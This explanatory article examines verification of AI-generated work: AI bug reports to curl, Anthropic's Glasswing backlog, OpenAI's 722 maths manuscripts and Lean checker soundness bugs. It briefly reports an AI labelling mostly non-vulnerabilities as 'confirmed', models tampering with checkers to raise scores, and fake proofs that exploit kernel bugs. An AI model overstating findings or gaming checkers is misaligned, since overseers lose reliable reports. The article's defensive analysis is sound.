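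A fault can be real even if an attempt to reproduce it fails, because curl runs on more than 110 operating systems and the fault may appear on only one of them. Even when a reproducer works, the fault may not be a vulnerability, so a person still has to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from it. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AI models that combine options in ways no real application is likely to. Other models find faults that occur every time, so any developer who wrote such code would notice at once.

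### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

In May 2026 curl's team received a report produced with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

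The word "confirmed" came from the AI system. According to a note on method, the system had rechecked each finding by inspecting the source code directly. Because the same system did both checks, it could easily repeat a misunderstanding of what curl promises its users. The report was still useful because it also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

A larger test came in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects (those whose code anyone can read and reuse). The first email disclosed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

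| Team's verdict | Mythos report, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

The 45 November findings came with reproducers. Of these, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have classified a few more findings as vulnerabilities a year earlier. One of the four findings that were not bugs proposed a fix that would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

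Anthropic had also found a high-severity vulnerability in curl not long before. Such vulnerabilities are rare in curl, and this one was Stenberg's reason for joining the service. But a scan that finds nothing doesn't show that the code has no vulnerabilities. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were producing no more findings. The security company AISLE then scanned curl and found six vulnerabilities within days, according to its own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

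### Hours of checking per real flaw

Suppose it takes three hours of work to check a report. If 5% of reports are vulnerabilities, the team has to check 20 reports to find one, which takes 60 hours. At 15% it has to check between six and seven, which takes 20 hours. In general,

hours per confirmed vulnerability = hours per report / share of reports confirmed

Each vulnerability therefore costs a third as much to confirm, but the total work still grows with the number of reports. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, put the rate at three to four a week. The table assumes four a week for 2025 and twice that for spring 2026:

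| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 4 | 8 |
| Share confirmed | 5% | 15% |
| Vulnerabilities found a week | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hours of checking per vulnerability | 60 | 20 |
| Total hours of checking a week | 12 | 24 |

The team finds six times as many vulnerabilities but spends twice as long checking reports. Three hours per report is near the low end of Stenberg's estimates, and he says good reports take longer to check than bad ones. If a report now takes six hours, the weekly total rises to 48 hours. According to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026, about ten reports arrived each day for several days that month, which would require 30 hours of checking a day even at three hours each.

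Much of this time is well spent, because about another 43% of the year's reports led to fixes for ordinary bugs. But Stenberg described the maintainers as strained and overloaded, and his wife had become worried about his working hours.

As with invented court cases, the recipient does most of the work of checking. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, having engineers review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, excluding any fixes.

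The project can't ignore minor reports, because if it refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This spreads the work among more people, though Stenberg acknowledges that it doesn't reduce the work per report. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Under its current policy, curl also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-written explanation.

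### The Glasswing backlog

Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of findings in open-source projects. By November 2 Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 of the listed findings were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had not been sent yet. The rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

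In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

The count of 217 understates the number of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported to them. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products with Mythos and fix without announcing them. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's sharp tone.

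Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, so the backlog doesn't consist mainly of known false reports. The valid findings include duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix. The rate doesn't cover the other 31,590 findings, which would take one person working full-time nearly 50 years to check at three hours each.

Anthropic says its main constraint is the number of people available to validate findings. OSS Scanner avoids this constraint by leaving the checking to maintainers, and Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for all findings. In a pilot described by Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft instead checked findings before sending them, and reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Checking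 first limits how many reports go out, but the organisation that chose to run the scan has to do the work.

curl has stayed in Anthropic's program so far, though Stenberg has said he may reconsider if the findings remain trivial. In the first week of December OSS Scanner sent another 25, all of low severity. Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026 says that the team will not look at them until it has released the next version of curl, which already has 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

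## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

curl's maintainers can test a reported fault by running a reproducer, but nobody can run a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. Somebody has to read it. If the author also claims to have solved an open problem, somebody has to check that it was still open, and in October 2025 OpenAI staff got that part wrong.

### Problems that were already solved

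The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, OpenAI researchers acknowledged this and deleted or revised their posts. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

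The mathematics was right, but the claim that the solutions were new was false, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. Like A-Lab's claim of new materials, it relied on a label in a database. GPT-5 had still done something useful, and Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, took the episode as a sign that AI can help with difficult literature searches.

OpenAI's next claims had better evidence. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946, and this time several mathematicians had reviewed and supported the proof, according to tokenfeed's *An AI disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years*. On August 1 the company published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical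 computer science* describes how people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and how the model then wrote a proof of each result in Lean, the proof assistant.

### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it chose to publish manuscripts on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

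The results were cheap to produce. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000.

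Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalised in Lean, out of the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the warning in OpenAI's README file that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

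### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant has to check every step of a proof, including those that a journal proof leaves for readers to fill in. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that the proof assistant Lean translates a proof down to the axioms of mathematics and checks that everything works.

Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The Lean code has three parts:

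1. The definition: *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. The formal statement: for every *n*, if *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd.
3. The proof: the author has to supply a whole number *m* for which *n*² = 2*m* + 1, and chooses *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k*.

Lean then checks that (2*k* + 1)² equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. Both sides equal 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, so the proof compiles, meaning Lean accepts it. If the author had chosen *m* = 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the two sides would have differed by 2*k*, and Lean would have reported an error.

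In Lean, an author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a proof should go. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean, does this with the theorem that 2 equals 2. Lean gives a warning but lets the author continue, which helps when planning a long proof. Anyone relying on the finished code has to check that no gaps remain.

Lean can also compile a statement that has no proof, because a statement only has to make sense, not be true. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard's version covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

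That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually find out why. A statement that is too easy does more damage. Suppose the author excluded the zeros by considering only cases in which *c* is smaller than *a*:

| Numbers covered | Is the statement true? | Can a proof compile? |
|---|---|---|
| All natural numbers, including 0 | No, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | No |
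| Positive whole numbers | Yes | Yes, and it proves Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Natural numbers with *c* smaller than *a* | Yes, because *aⁿ* alone is larger than *cⁿ* | Yes, in a few lines, but it proves almost nothing |

Lean would accept a proof of either the second or the third version. Only a reader who knows the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can tell that the third is missing something.

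### One wrong sign

On October 7, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had +1 where its conventions required −1. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

All three were related to the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry. Roughly, it predicts that certain abstract features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about "Weil classes", a standard test case for the conjecture, in a family of eight-dimensional shapes.

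A wrong sign is easy to miss when the correct sign depends on a convention, because the formula can look normal on its own. Lean would probably have caught this error, but none of the three manuscripts had a Lean proof. Once a definition includes the convention, a step with the opposite sign doesn't follow from it, and the proof doesn't compile.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated an outdated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) ("OpenAI Withdraws Three Mathematics Papers over a Sign Error, Terence Tao Reposts Call to 'Stop Working with OpenAI'"). Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics. Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals on November 12.

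### Lean code for a different theorem

Buzzard's November post sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code (13%), it doesn't, because the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

One example is a manuscript that claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. The conjecture, open since 1960, compares the "multiplicity", a numerical measure, of two related algebraic structures. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but the proof of the full conjecture still depends on the part of the argument that Lean has not checked. Another reader, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for a manuscript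 on the "homotopy hypothesis" has the same problem.

OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were unfinished and included whatever it had. Readers could still easily assume that the code proves all the main theorems. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, for instance, puts a "Lean" badge next to every group of papers with a formalisation in OpenAI's repository. The badge shows only that code exists, so a reader has to open the code to find out what it proves.

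The other 250 or so papers may still not match their formal versions exactly. Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet tested the collection systematically, though he had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail. A month earlier, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had been more critical, writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the papers and their formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

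The paper can also prove something other than the original problem. If a model misreads the problem and then writes both the paper and the Lean code, the two may match and still prove the wrong thing. It is safer for someone else to write the formal statement before the model starts. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of formal statements of open conjectures, which can be used this way once people have checked them.

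### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

An expert can read Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem in seconds, because it uses only whole numbers and powers. Other statements use concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library, does not yet define. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, but someone has to write the missing definitions and someone else has to check them. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof.

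A larger example is the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the start-up Axiom Math announced in November 2026. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the theorem lists them all. Most belong to regular families, but 26 "sporadic" groups do not, and each of these needs its own definition. The file with the formal statement relies on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter.

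Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In his view, Axiom's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right. This makes sense because the theorem is meant to list every finite simple group. If a mistaken definition left one out, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. The argument is weaker for a definition that let in an extra group, because the list could still include every finite simple group.

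Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that other experts are satisfied with Axiom's work. They were much less happy with a paper from Meta in May, which claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks but turned out to be full of errors.

### Running the code

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. This is usually easy to check, but AI systems can write proofs too large for an ordinary computer to compile. In early September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines, and asked Buzzard to look at it. He isolated the code from the rest of his machine, since unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. When he tried to compile it, his computer quickly ran out of memory.

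Buzzard told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. Checking a company's claim on hardware it supplied is not ideal, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test.

A formal proof adds little confidence in a theorem as well established as Fermat's, but it can add a great deal for a new result. Before the October release, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. Avigad and colleagues describe the version written for people as mostly incomprehensible, but because it came with a Lean proof, they see little doubt that the result is correct.

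Successful compilation still leaves a few loopholes, such as an extra axiom slipped into the code or an error in Lean's own kernel.

### What three withdrawals can show

All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that formal checking works. By Buzzard's count, about 45% of the 722 papers came with some code, so about 55% did not. The three withdrawals all stem from one wrong sign. If Lean made no difference, a single error in a randomly chosen manuscript would still fall in one without code about 55% of the time.

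The withdrawals don't give an error rate for the unformalised manuscripts either. Three out of roughly 400 is about 0.8%, but this counts only fatal errors that somebody had already found, and manuscripts that no specialist has read may contain others. For *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, Epoch AI looks for problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI says it avoids ordinary written proofs because evaluating them is laborious and error-prone even for people, and AI evaluations of advanced mathematics are not yet reliable.

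Comparing the manuscripts that have Lean code with those that don't would be difficult even with more data, because OpenAI did not choose at random which ones to formalise. A wrong proof can't become a valid Lean proof, so if the company tried to formalise everything, the failures would have ended up among the manuscripts without code. Difficult subjects would also be overrepresented there, since Mathlib lacks many of the definitions they need.

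The 4,000 attempts are little help in estimating how often the model is wrong when it seems to have succeeded. Most produced nothing publishable, but an attempt can fail because the model found no proof or because it found a wrong one that OpenAI rejected, and only the second kind of failure is relevant to that estimate.

A random sample would answer the question much better. If specialists checked 60 randomly chosen unformalised manuscripts and found no fatal errors, the true rate would very probably be below 5%. At a rate of 5%, the chance of finding none in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Formalising the same 60 would be more reliable, provided someone checked the statements.

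Any error rate for the manuscripts would need to be compared with that of human mathematicians, who also publish mistakes. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Those papers had been peer reviewed, while OpenAI's manuscripts were preprints.

If a formal proof compiles without gaps or extra axioms, and a competent reader has confirmed that it states the intended theorem, then the theorem is proved, no matter how unreliable the model that wrote the proof is.

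### What mathematicians objected to

Many of the objections were about how readable and useful the papers are, rather than sign errors. Avigad and colleagues wrote that the collection contains "astonishing and important mathematics", but that it was written with remarkable disregard for readers and most of the papers are impenetrable. They argue that mathematicians need to use a proof to explore connections and find better concepts, and that a formal proof nobody uses is worth little. In February, the company Math, Inc. produced Lean code for a famous sphere-packing result that a group of mathematicians was already formalising. The group soon found it easier to discard the code and do the work properly, with help from AI, than to clean it up.

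This criticism seems stronger for old theorems than for new ones. Mathematicians gain little from an unreadable proof of something they already believe. An unreadable proof of an open conjecture at least settles whether it is true, and people can look for a better proof knowing that the conjecture can be proved.

Another complaint was about the amount of work. More than three dozen mathematicians reacted to the release with words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's summary of a report by The Verge. If a specialist needed one week per manuscript, the roughly 400 without Lean code would take about eight years of full-time work. An association of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect the subject from AI said that mathematicians had not asked for this, and called the release of more than 700 files at once a display of power. It urged mathematicians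 to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao reposted its statement, 金融界 reports.

Others objected to the use of a closed model. An advisory group of leading mathematicians that OpenAI had recently helped assemble had asked companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Outsiders could not use the model, and OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten results. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had also warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

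The secrecy hinders understanding more than checking. A reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, just as anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. But without access to the model, mathematicians can't ask it to explain an obscure step, as they would normally ask a human author.

OpenAI followed the advisory group's advice on some aspects of publication, such as revisions and citations, but kept testing its internal models, arguing that this would speed up the development of tools for mathematics and other sciences. The company also said it was working to release the model responsibly, and that it would fund workshops on understanding major AI results and improve the writing in future papers. A spokesperson said that OpenAI corrects mistakes promptly and withdraws what it can't fix, and that this process is iterative, as with other research manuscripts.

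That is a reasonable description of how preprints work, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the three. But a mathematician who posts a preprint has usually spent months on it, and colleagues have one paper to check instead of hundreds. OpenAI could have held back the unformalised manuscripts until it had Lean proofs for them, as it did with the ten results in August. This might not have taken long. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and by November 9 the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI has instead promised to add formal proofs to the repository as it obtains them.

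## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that a proof checker accepted

A Lean proof is only as reliable as Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it proved nothing about the conjecture.

The conjecture is about a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. It halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive computer searches have found no exception.

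A real disproof would have to show that some number's sequence never reaches 1, because it either grows forever or enters a different loop. Kumar's file exploited a bug in the kernel, so it didn't need such a number. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect.

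Kumar knew the disproof was false. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses a different proof checker that he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's Claude, could find the cheat.

### Why one proof of False is enough

In Lean, False is a statement that should have no proof. Anyone who can prove it can prove everything else. Suppose a bug lets someone prove both that 2 + 2 = 4 and that 2 + 2 is not 4. The first result makes the statement "2 + 2 = 4 or the Collatz conjecture is false" true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the second result rules out the first part, so the Collatz conjecture must be false. The same argument would also prove that the conjecture is true.

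Logicians call a system unsound if it can prove False, and a bug that allows this is a soundness bug. Such a bug doesn't invalidate existing Lean proofs unless they use it.

### What the kernel failed to check

Most of Lean is outside the kernel, including the programs that search for proofs and the front end, which translates what people write into a form the kernel can read. Lean is designed on the assumption that any of this code may contain mistakes. If a search program produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it, so only the kernel has to be correct.

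The kernel works by checking types, much as a programming language might give an error for adding a number to a word. The Collatz bug was in how the kernel handled certain type definitions. An author can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list. An author can also nest one type inside another, for example by defining a family tree as a person and a list of family trees.

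To check a nested definition, the kernel writes a simpler auxiliary definition and checks that instead. If none of the definition's members used a parameter, the auxiliary version left it out, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Kumar's file could get a proof of False accepted by putting the right invalid expression in such a parameter.

Someone writing ordinary Lean could not have done this by accident, because the front end checks the same parameter and rejects the bad definition. Kumar's file bypassed the front end by using metaprogramming (code that runs while Lean processes a file) to pass the definition straight to the kernel.

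Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from. He also stressed that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

### Why a second checker accepted it too

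Lean stores each finished proof as data, so other programs can check it again. The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language, Rust. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but a week-old version also accepted Kumar's file.

That old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. In Lean, an expression that extracts one part of a larger object, such as the first number in a pair, includes the name of the object's type, and the old nanoda didn't check that name. The file put such an expression, with the wrong type name, in the place that the official kernel skipped. Nanoda processed the expression but accepted it because of the bug.

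Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Someone who had updated nanoda just before Kumar published would have seen it reject the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was a port of the kernel's. Its developers are trying to prove that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura thinks they would have found the bug when they reached that code.

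### Independence when someone is trying to cheat

Two checkers with unrelated errors should rarely accept the same wrong claim by chance, but someone building a deceptive proof can look for a file that triggers both errors. The bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda had different causes, so the two checkers were independent in the usual sense, but one file could still exploit both.

A second checker still makes cheating harder, because the attacker needs a usable bug in each checker and the bugs have to work together in one file. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable bug in any given checker. If the chances are independent, the attacker would find bugs in both of two checkers 4% of the time, and in all of five checkers about 0.03% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real chances are probably not independent, because an AI model that is good at finding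 bugs in one checker can be used on the others.

Separately written programs can also share mistakes. In September 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let the kernel skip a safety check and accept a bogus proof. Nanoda had accepted the same proof, but lean4lean probably did not have the bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Using both checkers is worthwhile because lean4lean shared the kernel's mistake in July and nanoda shared the one in September.

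### Four layers of defence

Lean's reference manual recommends different checks depending on whether the author of a proof is honest or may be trying to mislead. An honest author can make mistakes but doesn't try to get around the system. The manual tells readers to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

For a proof written in good faith, the basic check is that Lean reports no errors or unfinished steps, in which case two blue check marks appear next to the theorem. The marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result that is unfinished, so the next check is to list every axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) that the theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and an unfinished step in the theorem's proof or in any result it relies on adds another to the list.

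A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 shows why the list matters. It was short and had both blue check marks. The security company Trail of Bits found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, as it explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Under Lean's logical definition, the function should return an empty text if the requested piece starts at an astronomically large position, but the compiled version, which runs on the computer, returned the whole text.

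Lean lets authors use the result of a compiled program as a step in a proof, which is much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. The fake proof used the logical definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled program to show that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". This contradiction could prove Fermat's theorem, or anything else. But relying on a compiled program adds an axiom, which appeared in the list next to the three standard ones. A reader who saw it would know that the proof depended on the compiler being correct, as well as the kernel.

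The developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch between the two versions five days after it.

The list of axioms is trustworthy only if the proof's author can't tamper with it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a system that originally read the axioms from the log of an untrusted build. Code in the proof could print a fake report to that log, and in a test the system accepted a proof of False. The researchers now compute the list with a separate program, and they regularly test that program with a fake axiom to make sure it flags it.

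Rute (2025) had anticipated this. In May 2025, he argued on Lean's community forum that a checker for untrusted proofs should not rely on Lean's commands for listing axioms, because they are part of the user interface and may have bugs. He also proposed that the checker compare the proof with a reference statement that somebody else had written.

Lean's developers now maintain a tool called comparator that does this. It works as follows:

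1. Someone trustworthy writes a file with the theorem's statement and a gap where the proof should go.
2. The untrusted author submits a file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

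Any code in the submission runs only in the sandbox, so it can't interfere with the final checks. A setting for hostile submissions runs several kernels instead of one.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses comparator to judge AI models' proofs of mathematical conjectures. The model works in one container and comparator runs in another, and neither has network access. This should prevent a model from raising its score by tampering with the checker, a risk also seen in Sakana's speed tests.

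The two fake proofs would have fared very differently under these checks:

| Check | What it is meant to stop | Would it catch the fake Fermat proof? | Would it catch the Collatz disproof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors or unfinished steps | Mistakes and gaps in the theorem's own proof | No | No |
| List of axioms | Gaps in earlier results, extra assumptions | Yes | No |
| Comparator with the official kernel, before the July fix | Altered statements, theorems that skip the kernel | Yes | No |
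| Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda as well | Bugs found in only one of the kernels | Yes | Yes |

None of these layers checks that the trusted statement means what people think it means. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a deliberately misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture, with a proof, to comparator's public website. The proof passed all six kernel checks because it was a valid proof of the misstated version.

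### AI searches for kernel bugs

In March 2026, a search with an AI model found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. That result did not rule out bugs in Lean's kernel. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his file, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

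After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. It found several, though some had no known effect on soundness. The August release notes from Lean (2026) identify one as a soundness bug that, like the Collatz bug, could get past comparator if comparator ran only the official kernel. De Moura reports that Nanoda caught all the mistakes found in this search.

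Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which the developers blocked in the September release. One overflowed a counter that Lean uses to manage memory, and needed a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It did not affect checkers built without Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. In total, the release notes from late July to mid-September describe at least eight soundness bugs in the kernel and closely related code.

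A count like this can rise because people are looking harder, so a rise doesn't mean that Lean got worse. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the Collatz fix, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs in earlier years. He attributes the "short spike" of 2026 to AI models becoming very good at finding bugs. Lean's developers can use the same models that an attacker can, and so far they seem to have fixed the bugs quickly.

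### Smaller kernels or more kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) contrasts two ways of adding a feature such as nested types. Developers can build it into the kernel as a new rule, which is quick, but a mistake in the rule can make the whole system unsound. Or they can construct it outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. A mistake there may stop the feature from working, but it can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step against those axioms.

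Isabelle takes the second route for recursive functions, data types and much else. Paulson admits that the work is "like breaking rocks". Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light and HOL4, two related systems that have had even fewer. His "ultimate" choice is Candle, the checker that Kumar co-wrote, which is a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct.

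Paulson is also sceptical of second checkers. They work on stored proofs, which take up a lot of memory, and he compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz case, the second checker also missed the error. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

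De Moura, by contrast, thinks checking with an independent kernel still works if people keep both kernels up to date, because the Collatz file needed two distinct bugs in two programs, one of them already fixed. Stored proofs make this possible, since anyone can write a new kernel and run it on the same data. The developers add in their slides that disagreements between kernels expose bugs in them. Lean has a public website where people can submit new kernels.

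The later bugs support de Moura on this point. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug from Selsam's first search. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from attempts to pass off false theorems as real, but they show that a second kernel can reject what the first would accept. The September bug that got past both kernels supports Paulson. His argument for small kernels also holds up well, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of built-in feature he objects to.

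Lean's developers are now doing some of both. They have simplified the logic that a checker has to implement, and a new tool translates Lean's built-in types into simpler forms. The tool caught two exploits of one of the September bugs, as did nanoda. By early December, Breitner had counted 36 checkers on the public website.

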